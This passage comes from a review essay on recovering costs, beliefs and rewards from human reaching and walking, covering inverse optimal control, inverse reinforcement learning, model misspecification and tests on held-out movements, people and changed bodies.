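which is u = 0.5w/(0.25w + r). Since b is really 1, the hand moves a distance u. If it stops at 0.8, w/r must be 2.67. The hand stops where it did in the earlier cases, but this person cares less about accuracy than a ratio of 4 would suggest. They reached so far only because they underestimated the effect of their command, and they expected to stop at 0.4.

Someone who can see their hand will soon notice such a large error and correct it. False beliefs are therefore a bigger problem in unfamiliar tasks and in tasks where people rarely learn the results of their actions.

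Less obvious errors can persist in a simple task. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) reanalysed recordings of three people who used a computer mouse to follow a blurred blob on a screen. The blob took random steps, so its last step did not help predict its next one. The paper compared a model of perception alone with models that added noise in the person's actions, a cost for moving the mouse, and finally the person's own belief about how the blob moved. The model with all three additions predicted each person's data best. For two of the people, the fitted belief included a velocity, as if they expected the blob to keep drifting in the same direction.

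Nobody asked these people what they expected, so the evidence for the false belief is that including it in the model improved the predictions. In a separate experiment, three people followed a target with a finger, and the model that included personal beliefs predicted best for only two of them.

The reverse confusion also occurs in the tracking study, where a preference can look like poor eyesight. A person who finds it tiring to move the mouse will lag behind the blob, and a model that leaves out the effort of moving can fit that lag only with a higher estimate of the person's visual uncertainty. Across five of the six levels of blur, the estimates from the perception-only model averaged 3.46 times the values from a standard vision test. The full model lowered the average to 2.39 times, so it probably still leaves something out, although standard tests of perception often disagree with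 one another too. Straub and Rothkopf's *Correction* (2024) fixed a coding error that had affected this comparison but not the models fitted to the tracking data.

Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, infer beliefs and rewards together. Inverse rational control assumes that people and animals do what is best according to their own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. The researchers first train a neural network to act well under many combinations of beliefs and rewards. They then search for the combination that makes the recorded actions most probable. Because the network is already trained on all these combinations, they don't have to work out the best actions again for each one they try.

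The tests used simulated agents that steered through a virtual world toward a "firefly" that flashed briefly and disappeared. An agent earned a reward if it stopped close enough to where the firefly had been. One unknown was how far the agent believed each command would move it (b in the small example). In the simpler version of the task, the true values nearly always fell within the method's 95 percent confidence intervals.

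Daptardar and colleagues say that inferring both the rewards and the believed dynamics is in general ill-posed, meaning the data do not determine a single answer. The problem becomes solvable if the researcher restricts the possible models enough. The unknowns they describe in their two tests are gains and noise levels, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the method separates a strange belief from a strange preference.

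### Data that separate beliefs from costs

Changing a cost by a known amount can expose a false belief. Suppose an experimenter doubles the weight on accuracy, perhaps by doubling the payment for it. For the person who understands their arm, the ratio rises from 4 to 8, and they stop at 0.89. For the person who plans as though b were 0.5, it rises from 2.67 to 5.33, and they stop at 1.14, past the target. In this task, nobody who knew their own b would overshoot, since going past the target reduces accuracy and takes more effort.

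The experimenter could also ask people where they expect to stop, or change the dynamics without warning, for instance by having a robot push on the moving hand. The first few movements after such a change still reflect the old belief.

For perception, there is now a theorem about which data are sufficient. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, consider someone who glimpses a tilted bar and reports its angle. The person combines what they saw with a prior, which is their belief about how common each angle is, and gives the answer with the lowest expected cost. The cost of an error is its size raised to a power p, so p = 2 means squared error. When the sensory noise is small and the same on every trial, a person with prior 1 and power p₁ gives the same answers as a person with power p₂ and

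prior 2 ∝ prior 1 × J^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

Here J, the Fisher information, measures how precisely the person's senses register each angle. Suppose J is four times as high for upright bars as for slanted ones. Someone who thinks all angles are equally common and minimises squared error then behaves just like someone who thinks upright bars are twice as common and minimises the fourth power of the error. No number of trials under these conditions can distinguish these two people. Acerbi (2014) had already pointed out that behavior does not determine a unique combination of beliefs, noise and costs.

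Hahn and colleagues proved that two different levels of sensory noise are almost always enough to tell beliefs from costs, because the two affect people's errors differently as the noise grows. The researcher needs to know only that the noise levels differ, not how large they are. Showing the bar for a longer or shorter time changes the noise. In the team's simulations, going from one noise level to four could help more than doubling the number of trials.

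They confirmed the pattern in existing data from people who saw tilted patterns for between 20 milliseconds and 1 second. With 2,000 trials at a single viewing time, all the values of p they tried fitted almost equally well. With the same number of trials spread over two viewing times with very different precision, some values fitted clearly better than others. Across all the data, a high power, such as 8, fitted better than the squared error that researchers often assume.

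One exception to the theorem arises in a task researchers often study, judging durations. People's errors tend to grow in proportion to the duration, and a bell-shaped prior on a logarithmic scale describes their beliefs well. With this combination, experimenters can't separate the belief from the cost, no matter how many noise levels they test. They have to change people's beliefs instead, for example by exposing them to a different range of durations. Hahn's group showed in simulation that this should work, but has not yet tried it on people.

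These results apply to judgments of a single quantity, such as an angle or a duration. A reach involves many quantities that change together, and no comparable guarantee covers it. Even so, a researcher can probably separate beliefs from costs better by varying how much the person can see than by recording more trials under the same conditions.

All of this assumes that a person's beliefs and costs are separate. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, tested this with different pairs of prior beliefs and costs that call for the same behavior. Switching people from one pair to another should affect their behavior while they relearn if they represent beliefs and costs separately, but not if they have only learned which response works. The results supported separate beliefs and costs in a timing task, but not in a task where people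 adjusted to a rotation between their movements and what they saw. The rotation task is closer to ordinary reaching, so for some movements there may be no separate belief and cost to recover.

### Mistaken beliefs and missing options in AI

Inverse reinforcement learning also needs a model of the dynamics, meaning how actions change the world. Daptardar and colleagues credit Boularias and co-workers with a 2011 method that uses sampled behavior to allow for unknown dynamics, and Herman and co-workers with a 2016 method that estimates rewards and dynamics together. But a machine that learns the true dynamics can still misread a person who is wrong about them. If it has learned that b is 1, it will still infer a ratio of 4 for the person who thinks b is 0.5.

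In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine treated people's poor actions as sensible ones under a false belief about the dynamics, and inferred that belief from behavior. A machine meant to help would stop the hand at 0.8 if it copied the mistaken person. Given both the person's belief and the true ratio of 2.67, it would stop the hand at 0.73, where the person would have stopped if they had understood their own arm.

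People can also be unaware of some of their options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts because they didn't notice a larger, cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the shopper values the bright bag 2 units more than the plain one or 2 units less, and assumes the shopper is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. One purchase of the bright bag makes the robot 88 percent confident that the shopper prefers it, and a second makes it 98 percent confident. But if the shopper never noticed the plain bag, neither purchase is evidence of which bag they prefer.

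This is the same kind of error as leaving out a limit on how far an arm can stretch. In both cases, the observer thinks the person rejected an option they never had.

Freedman and colleagues measured how much reward a robot loses when it is wrong about which routes a person could choose from. In small simulated grid worlds, a person demonstrated routes to a goal through more or less lava, and the robot used the demonstrations to infer how much the person disliked lava and delay. The researchers varied which routes were available to the person and which ones the robot thought were available. In most runs the robot lost nothing, because the wrong inference led to the same route as the correct one would have. The average loss was close to zero when the best route was available to the person and the robot knew about it.

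The average loss was 0.23 when the person lacked the best route and the robot's list contained all the person's real options plus some they didn't have. It rose to 2.06 when the robot's list also left out some real options, and the worst case was a loss of 24.7. In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of what the person preferred. For example, a person might have only two routes, both bad, and choose the one with slightly less lava. If the robot doesn't know about the other bad route and believes that several shorter, safer ones were available, it will conclude that the person likes lava and long walks.

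Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume too many options rather than too few. A list of everything the person could have done will usually include something worse than what they chose, which prevents a complete reversal. But a longer list would not help in the peanut example, because the robot's list already contained both bags and it wrongly assumed that the shopper had considered both.

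## How wrong the model of choice can be

A researcher can have the right candidate cost functions, model of the body and account of a person's beliefs, and still infer the wrong values if the person doesn't choose the way the method assumes. Every fit depends on a model of how people choose, and the fitted reward is the one that would have produced the recorded movement if that model were correct. But people also act from habit, look only a few steps ahead and make systematic mistakes.

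### Three models of choice

Most studies of movement assume that people optimise perfectly. Inverse reinforcement learning also uses this model, along with the two noisy ones mentioned earlier. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing an action of value V is proportional to e^(βV). At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person comes closer to optimising perfectly.

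The third model, maximum causal entropy, describes a person who maximises the expected total, over all steps t, of

γᵗ(R + αH)

where γ is the discount factor, R is the reward at that step, H measures how evenly the person spreads their choices over the available actions, and α sets how much this spread counts. Skalse and Abate illustrate the idea with two train routes. One is direct, and the other is slightly faster if the traveller catches every connection. A perfect optimiser might take the faster route, while someone who expects to make mistakes might prefer the direct one. The entropy term roughly captures this kind of caution.

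### Strong preferences or careful choices

In the Boltzmann model, β and V appear only as a product. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so an observer can't tell from behavior whether a person has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully.

We can see this by making the hand in the small example noisy. Let the probability of stopping at x be proportional to

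e^(−β[w(1 − x)² + r x²])

The stops then form a bell curve centred on w/(w + r), with variance 1/(2β(w + r)). If they average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the researcher learns that w/r = 4 and that β(w + r) = 50. Both w = 4, r = 1, β = 10 and w = 40, r = 10, β = 1 fit these results.

The difference doesn't matter for predicting this reach, but it does when something outside the task competes with the reach. Stopping at 0.5 instead of 0.8 raises the cost by 0.45 under the smaller weights and by 4.5 under the larger ones. A payment worth 2 units would usually persuade the person with the smaller weights to stop at 0.5, but not the person with the larger ones. An offer of known value can therefore reveal the scale of the weights.

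### A habit that looks like changing priorities

A person might always move their hand 0.8, wherever the target is, without weighing accuracy against effort. A researcher who assumes optimisation would infer w/r = 4 with the target at 1, but 0.8/(2 − 0.8), or about 0.67, with the target at 2. The person would seem to care one-sixth as much about accuracy, relative to effort, when the target is farther away.

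More trials at the same two targets would make these ratios more precise but wouldn't make them correct. The 2025 paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* distinguishes statistical misspecification, where the fitted functions are not flexible enough to represent the behavior or its values, from behavioral misspecification, where the person doesn't follow the assumed model of choice. Under behavioral misspecification, the fitted reward is still well defined but might not be the person's own.

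Weights that change with the situation may also reflect a real change of priorities. Perhaps the far target is worth fewer points, so the person has less reason to reach it. A researcher can distinguish this from a habit in several ways:

- Put the target at 0.5. Anyone trading accuracy against effort will stop short of it, whatever their weights. The person with the habit will overshoot to 0.8.
- Keep the target at 1 and add a load that doubles the cost of effort. Someone whose w/r was 4 will now stop at about 0.67, and the person with the habit will still stop at 0.8.
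- Keep the distance fixed and change the points. If priorities depend on the points, the movement will change. If the points stay fixed and only the distance changes, w/r should stay the same.

The person needs enough practice with the load to know what it does, because otherwise a hand that still moves 0.8 may reflect an outdated belief about the arm. Partial habits are harder to detect. Someone who stops halfway between their habitual stopping point and the best one will move about 0.73 under the load, and a researcher will infer a ratio of 2.75 when the true one is 2.

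### Why simplicity cannot separate a reward from irrationality

These tests compare two specific explanations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could conclude without limiting the explanations in advance. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, a rule that turns rewards into behavior and contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. They assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

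Even this is not enough. For any reward at all, some planner turns it into the observed behavior. If a person stops at 0.8D for every target distance D, for example, the observer could explain this in at least four ways:

- The person minimises 4(D − x)² + x² and plans well.
- The person wants nothing in particular and stops at 0.8D by habit.
- The person's only wish is to stop at exactly 0.8D.
- The person wants to miss the target and to waste effort, but always picks the worst option by their own standards.

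More observations don't help, because the observer can always attribute whatever the person does next to a habit or a wish. Equivalent rewards are less of a problem, since an observer can often distinguish them by watching the person in more tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and co-workers to a machine that acts on the person's behalf without knowing their reward. Whatever the machine does, it falls short under some possible reward by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

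When many explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward. Any such program can also be used to produce the person's behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. The habit explanation is only a little longer than that behavior program, because its reward is zero everywhere. So is the explanation that the person wants to do exactly what they do. The reversed explanation adds only two minus signs to the true one, so it is almost exactly as simple. A machine that acted on the reversed explanation would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

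Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation of a person's behavior is much more complex than the simplest ones. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person has to state how strong such biases are and which parts of the behavior count as mistakes. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between and within cultures, and even one person's answers change with the order of the questions.

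The argument has two weak points. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Second, they only conjecture that the true explanation is complex, although the problem of the reversed reward doesn't depend on that conjecture. A rule that also penalised slow programs would not remove the simple but wrong explanations.

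The best reply comes from Armstrong and Mindermann themselves, who say their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set will be enough. In the reaching example, assuming that people choose what is better for them more often than what is worse rules out the reversed explanation. Assuming that the person is trading accuracy against effort rules out the other two rivals and leaves w/r = 4. The argument therefore shows only that values cannot be learned from behavior without any assumptions about how people choose.

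An observer could also look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want the money and believe, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. She takes the same action in both cases, even though the rewards are exact opposites. Reading the procedure in Alice's head would reveal which reward she has if the observer knew which part of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner. Identifying those parts in a human brain is itself a hard problem.

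Another approach is to learn the behavioral model from people whose rewards are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system on examples of behavior paired with rewards, so that it can infer the reward behind new behavior, even behavior that is far from optimal. The argument still applies, because someone has to supply the rewards in the examples. An experimenter who tells people to hit a target and records "hit the target" as their reward assumes that they want to do as they were told, which is reasonable for a simple reach.

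### Which errors each model tolerates

A researcher who has chosen a behavioral model can work out which errors in it are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the assumed model and how the person actually chooses as two functions from rewards to behavior. With unlimited data, the researcher finds a reward that would produce the observed behavior under the assumed model. The assumed model is robust to the error if this reward is always equivalent to the true one.

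The results below use two standards of equivalence between rewards. The weaker one requires two rewards to have the same best policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a machine has to choose between imperfect options. The results also assume that the researcher has the right discount factor and dynamics.

| Assumed model | When it gives the right best policies | When it gives the right ranking of all policies |
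|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | Only if the model is exactly right and the person sometimes takes every best action | Not in general, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | If the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only if β is the sole error |
| Maximum causal entropy | Under a condition with no simple description | Only if α is the sole error |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the reward. If the researcher only needs to identify the better option, the Boltzmann model can be much further from how people actually choose. Suppose someone picks the better of two options 60 percent of the time, however much better it is. A researcher who assumes β = 1 will infer a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, every time. This correctly identifies the better option, but if the true difference is 10 in one choice and 0.1 in another,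 the researcher will think the two choices matter equally.

A person with a systematic bias may take the best action less often than a worse one, and then even the weaker guarantee fails. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person in a grid world who looks at most four steps ahead, and so heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one farther off. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice will conclude that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one.

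### Small errors, large reversals

The discount factor is hard to measure, and Skalse and Abate note that published estimates for people vary widely. In their 2023 paper, they proved that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the policies that are best under the inferred reward may not be best under the true one. They supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct reward.

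Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that this isn't guaranteed. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate it, they first remove the parts of each reward that don't affect how it ranks policies, then scale both to the same length and take half the distance between them. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means that they are unrelated. A behavioral model is ε-robust to an error if it meets four conditions:

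1. The inferred reward is always within ε of the true one.
2. This would also hold if the model were correct.
3. The model can account for every behavior the person might show.
4. The model really does differ from the person's way of choosing.

They proved that an error in the discount factor, however small, rules out any guarantee better than 0.5. This holds for all three standard models, provided that actions affect what happens next.

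A choice between two routes shows how this can happen. A person can travel directly to a destination, for a reward of 0, or stop on the way, for a reward of 1 on the first leg and 0 on the second. The person's discount factor for the second leg is 0.95, but the researcher assumes 0.90. Any pair of rewards a and b for the two legs then fits the behavior if a + 0.90b = 1, including a = 91 and b = −100. With the correct discount factor, that pair gives the stop a value of 91 − 95 = −4, so a machine using both would choose the direct route. A smaller error reverses the choice only if the rewards are larger and still nearly cancel. If the researcher had assumed 0.94, the penalty on the second leg would have to exceed 100.

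Errors in the dynamics have the same effect. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a person walks on a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to take them right, up and right, or down and right. One person gets a reward of 3 for going right and 0 for either diagonal. Another gets −3 for going right and 3 for either diagonal. A step to the right is worth 1 on average to both, so they behave alike. On a firm floor, the first would step right and the second would avoid it. A researcher who thinks the floor is firm will infer the same reward for both people and will be badly wrong about at least one of them. The figure of 0.5 comes from this problem, because any single reward must be at least 0.5 away from one of two opposite rewards.

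The same paper proves that no continuous behavioral model, including the two noisy ones, is robust to small changes in the observed behavior. With β = 1, a person who values one option 0.01 more than another picks it 50.25 percent of the time, and a person with the opposite preference picks it 49.75 percent of the time. A tiny change in behavior can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Someone this close to indifferent loses little from a wrong choice, but excluding small rewards does not remove the problem, because a reward can be large and still consist mostly of shaping terms that don't affect behavior.

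The model may also assume the wrong form of discounting. Many people prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, but 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. No constant discount factor can produce both choices, but hyperbolic discounting can, because it makes a day's delay matter less when it is far off. Skalse and Abate (2024) extended their analysis to people who discount this way in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, and found that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't infer enough about such a person's reward to identify the best policy.

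### Worst cases and ordinary errors

These theorems are compatible with the result from the simulated walker described earlier, where the researchers could still identify the largest weight after getting the leg mass wrong by 10 percent. The theorems concern the worst case among all possible rewards, or very broad classes of them, and one bad case is enough to rule out a guarantee. The walking study fitted a few non-negative weights on fixed cost terms, which left little room for large rewards that nearly cancel.

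The two routes show how much such a restriction can help. If neither leg can have a reward larger than 10 in size, assuming 0.90 instead of 0.95 changes the value of the stop by at most 0.5, which is too little to reverse a preference of 1. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results if the true reward satisfies the restriction. It may not here, since the limit of 10 excludes the rewards of someone who takes a course that takes 94 units of effort now and brings 100 later.

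Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had already found that reward inference can be either fragile or stable when the behavioral model is wrong. They proved that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. However, their proof changes the person's choice probabilities at exactly the actions in the data, which an ordinary bias is unlikely to do.

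Under a further condition, they proved that the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most

(2/c) × D

where D is the average difference between the person's actual choice probabilities and the assumed ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number c describes how sharply the probability of the observed actions curves as the parameters change. If D is 0.01, the bound is 0.02 when c is 1 and 2 when c is 0.01. A behavioral model can therefore be nearly right and still guarantee little if the behavior hardly depends on some of the weights.

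The condition, called strong log-concavity, requires c to be positive everywhere. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it, but report that many natural biases satisfy it. In grid worlds and a moon-landing game, small errors in the behavioral model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward, either with simulated biases or with a bias derived from real people's play. Skalse and Abate object that Hong's group left the condition mostly unexamined and assumed that only one reward fits the data best. They also note that two rewards can have similar parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders. These objections apply more to the theorem than to the experiments, which are the better guide to ordinary errors in tasks like these.

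*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The method chooses the dynamics under which an expert demonstrates a task, so that the inferred reward will also work under other dynamics. If the expert doesn't follow the assumed model, the guarantee still holds, with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the optimum. The guarantee is therefore useful for a skilled demonstrator but weak for one with a strong bias.

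Larger errors in the behavioral model can also seriously impair reward inference in ordinary tasks. In simulations of random decision problems and of driving, Chan and colleagues compared a robot that had the correct model of a person's irrationality with one that always assumed Boltzmann choice. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did, and some kinds of irrationality even made rewards easier to infer when the robot had the correct model.

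The walking study can't show how serious such errors are for movement, because its simulated walker always optimised exactly and the researchers varied only other assumptions. A short list of cost terms doesn't protect against these errors. Even in a model with only two non-negative weights, the person who always moves 0.8 appears to have a w/r of 4 at one target and 0.67 at another.

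## Testing inferred costs on movements they were not fitted to

A researcher who recorded that person only with the target at 1 would not notice the mistake, because the fitted ratio of 4 reproduces every stop. The mistake appears only when the researcher uses the ratio to predict a stop at another target. An out-of-sample test like this one uses an inferred cost to predict behavior outside the data used to fit it. It is the most direct check on the fifth premise, that a cost inferred from some movements also governs others.

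### What makes a test hard to pass

Researchers can test an inferred cost on six kinds of movement, listed here roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Fitted trials: the recordings that supplied the weights.
2. Held-out trials: other recordings of the same person doing the same task.
3. New targets or speeds.
4. New people.
5. Changed dynamics, such as a load, a weak muscle or a robot that pushes on the hand.
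6. A different task, such as walking when the weights came from reaching.

The small example shows why the easy tests can miss a wrong cost. Squared and linear effort can both explain a stop at 0.8 when the target is at 1, so a researcher who assumed the wrong one would pass the first two tests however many trials there were. A target at distance 2 would distinguish them, because squared effort predicts a stop at 1.6 and linear effort predicts one at 1.8.

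For a target at distance D, the two predictions differ by 0.2 × |D − 1|, so a new target is a strong test only if it is far from the old one. Suppose individual stopping points have a standard deviation of 0.1. With the target at 1.1, the predictions are 0.88 and 0.90, and it takes about 100 trials to reduce the standard error to half the difference between them, compared with one trial when the target is at 2.

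The same applies to changes in the task. For a target at distance 1, a load that doubles the cost of effort moves the predicted stop to 0.67 for squared effort and 0.6 for linear effort. Doubling the payment for accuracy moves it to 0.89 and 0.90, which are almost impossible to tell apart. The order of the list is only a guide, because a test is hard when plausible rival costs predict a different result.

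### Held-out trials of the same reach

Many studies don't test inferred costs beyond the trials used to fit them. Bečanović and colleagues note that researchers rarely even solve the forward problem with weights from the residual method. Oguz, Zhou and Wollherr (2018), in *A Hybrid Framework for Understanding and Predicting Human Reaching Motions*, point out that researchers had verified the proposed costs of reaching only in specific settings, mostly in two dimensions. Berret's group checked their composite cost on the same people and task they had fitted it to.

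Mehrdad's group went further in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They took recordings of two people from the bar experiment. For each of the five starting postures, they fitted weights to ten reaches by one person, then predicted that person's other ten reaches and 20 by the second person. They tried one set of weights for the whole reach and separate sets for six or eight phases of it. The average errors in the joint angles, in degrees, were:

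| Weights | Fitted reaches | Same person, other reaches | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 10.4 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| Six phases | 6.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Eight phases | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

Seven candidate costs and eight phases give 56 weights for each posture, so some overfitting was likely, and the table shows it. The error grows by 2.6 degrees from the fitted reaches to the second person with eight phases, but by only about 1 degree with a single set of weights. Even so, the weights that change during the reach predicted both people better than the fixed weights did, which would not have happened if they had only been fitting noise.

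The averages do not show the large differences between postures. For one posture, the eight-phase error rose from 7.3 degrees on the fitted reaches to 13.6 on the same person's other reaches.

Testing on held-out trials can reveal weights that were fitted to noise, but not weights that compensate for a cost missing from the candidate list. If the list leaves out something that affects every reach from a given posture in the same way, the phase weights can absorb its effect and reproduce it in the held-out trials too. The researchers fitted each posture separately, so they never predicted reaches from a posture outside the fit. They could do this with the same recordings by fitting the weights to four postures and predicting reaches from the fifth.

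### New speeds and distances

*Recovering Optimal Cost Functions for Natural Walking* (Weng, 2022) fitted the cost weights of a simulated body with 18 muscles to recordings of people walking at prescribed speeds, and found that the weights changed with speed. *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach to Explain Human Arm Reaching Control* (Oguz, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) similarly found, for a large set of reaches in free space, that the balance between costs on the motion itself and costs on the forces producing it varied with the reaching task and with the arm's starting and ending positions.

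A good way to test whether a cost inferred from slow walking transfers to fast walking is to predict fast walking with the slow-walking weights and compare the error with that of weights fitted to fast walking. If the two errors are close, the change in the weights hardly matters for prediction. This test is more informative than comparing the weights alone. A change in the weights doesn't prove that the cost fails to transfer, because very different weights can predict nearly the same movement, and a habit or a candidate cost missing from the model can also make the weights change.

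Falisse, Serrancolí and colleagues (2019) found in *Rapid predictive simulations with complex musculoskeletal models* that a single cost could cover a wide range of speeds. They simulated a body with 92 muscles in the legs and trunk. The cost had five main terms: energy use, muscle activity, joint acceleration, the torque from ligaments and other passive tissue, and effort in the arms. They adjusted the weights of these terms by hand until the simulation walked like one healthy adult at 1.33 metres per second, then kept the weights fixed.

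With these weights, the simulation walked at low speeds and ran at high ones, between 0.73 and 2.73 metres per second. It switched from walking to running at 2.23 metres per second, slightly above the 1.89 to 2.16 reported for people. Energy use per metre and stride frequency changed with speed much as they do in people. The running was less accurate, because in most cases the feet stayed on the ground too long.

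Nobody designed the cost to produce running, so the switch is a success. It doesn't contradict Weng's result, because Falisse and colleagues judged their simulations mainly by eye and by general trends, and the weights could change somewhat with speed without altering those trends.

In *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking*, Carlisle and Kuo varied the distance. Most research on walking concerns steady speeds, but about half of everyday walks last fewer than 16 steps, and much of a short walk goes on speeding up and slowing down. They proposed that people minimise

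energy used + c × time taken

where c is the energy a person would spend to save a second. In their simulations, speed rises and falls in a rounded curve on short walks, and the peak speed increases with distance until it levels off. Changing c makes the whole family of curves faster or slower but barely changes their shape.

Ten people then walked ten distances of up to 12.7 metres, starting and finishing at rest. Their speed curves had the predicted shapes, and their peak speeds rose with distance toward an average of about 1.5 metres per second. When Carlisle and Kuo divided each person's peak speeds by that person's own maximum, the variation between people fell by 54 percent. How fast someone walks 12 metres is therefore a good predictor of how fast they will walk 2 metres, as expected if each person has a single c.

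The journal's reviewers raised three reservations that affect how much this result shows. The comparison between the simulations and the people was only qualitative. The rival theories, such as that people always walk at the speed that uses the least energy per metre, were easy to beat. The original title, which Carlisle and Kuo then changed, stated that people optimise their speed to save energy and time, but they could have shown this directly only by changing the two costs independently.

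A simplified long walk shows why independent changes matter. Suppose a person walking at a steady speed v uses energy at a rate of 1 + bv². Each metre takes 1/v seconds, so its total cost is

(1 + c)/v + bv

which is lowest at v = √((1 + c)/b). Ana has c = 3 and b = 2, and Ben has c = 1 and b = 1, so both walk at about 1.41. Ana puts a higher value on time, but walking takes more out of her. More recordings of their ordinary walking speed would never reveal this difference. If each of them puts on a pack that adds 1 to b, Ana will walk at about 1.15 and Ben at 1.

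### New people

The 2025 reaching study tested its weights on only one new person, and the researchers knew of no earlier study that had tested reaching weights on someone new. Their 2026 paper used more people but held none of them out for testing. Mehrdad and colleagues fitted their shared schedule of weights to 75 reaches, one per person in each posture, and scored it on the same people and postures. The errors for the five postures average about 12.5 degrees, although the paper reports an overall error of 11.2 degrees.

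When the researchers in that paper gave each person their own schedule of weights for all five postures, the posture errors again averaged about 12.5 degrees, so personal weights had no advantage over shared ones. When they fitted each posture separately for each person, the error fell to 9.6 degrees. For these reaches, a new posture may therefore be a harder test of the weights than a new person.

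Differences between people can matter far more after a stroke. In *Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait*, Bečanović, Bonnet and colleagues (2025) studied two men who each had one leg weakened by a stroke. A leg has many more muscles than joints, so many combinations of muscle forces produce the same torques. To find which cost determines how a person divides the work among the muscles, the researchers took 15 candidate costs from earlier studies and fitted their weights to ten walking cycles for each leg. They then used each man's fitted cost to predict the muscle forces in the other man's corresponding leg.

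The table gives the typical error in newtons. Its last column shows the error of whichever single candidate did best on that leg.

| Leg | Cost fitted to this leg | Cost from the other man | Best single candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1, stronger leg | 178 | 184 | 187 |
| Man 2, stronger leg | 205 | 216 | 208 |
| Man 1, weaker leg | 213 | 283 | 236 |
| Man 2, weaker leg | 165 | 257 | 181 |

For the stronger legs, the cost inferred from the other man did almost as well as the one inferred from the leg itself, but for the weaker legs it did much worse. On Man 1's weaker leg, 13 of the 15 single candidate costs from the literature had a smaller error than the cost inferred from Man 2.

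Used alone, muscle power (the product of a muscle's force and its speed) predicted Man 2's weaker leg well, with an error of 181 newtons, but its error of 303 newtons for Man 1's weaker leg was one of the worst results for that leg. Despite this difference, muscle power had the largest weight in both legs, at 0.56 for Man 1 and 0.90 for Man 2. Someone comparing only the weights might conclude that the two legs follow a similar principle.

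The first column of the table measures only fit. The paper describes these errors as coming from held-out data, but all ten walking cycles were used in the fit. The muscle forces are estimates, calculated from the muscles' electrical activity with a model of each man's body. Two patients are too few to tell whether the poor transfer comes from the severity of the stroke, ordinary differences between people, or errors in the body models. Still, the poor transfer shows that someone planning treatment for one patient should not rely on a cost inferred from another.

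### Changed bodies and forces

A change in the dynamics tests a cost in a way that copying cannot pass. The old movement is no longer the best one, so the researcher has to work out a new one from the cost. Falisse and colleagues made several such changes to their simulated body while keeping the weights fixed:

- When they weakened the hip muscles by 50, 75 and 90 percent, the trunk swayed more and the steps became wider, as in patients with weak hips.
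- When they weakened the calf muscles, the knees bent more and the strides became shorter, as in some children whose calf muscles are weak.
- When they replaced one lower leg with a passive prosthesis, the torques at both ankles resembled those of six people who had lost a leg below the knee.

Weights chosen for a single walk thus yield a wide range of predictions, but it is hard to tell how much of their success is due to the cost function. Falisse and colleagues say that body mechanics may determine much of how people walk, which would explain why they got human-like walking from several different cost functions. They add that other weights or terms might do just as well. To support these particular weights, they would have to show that a rival cost function also fits the original walk but fails to predict walking with weak muscles or a prosthesis.

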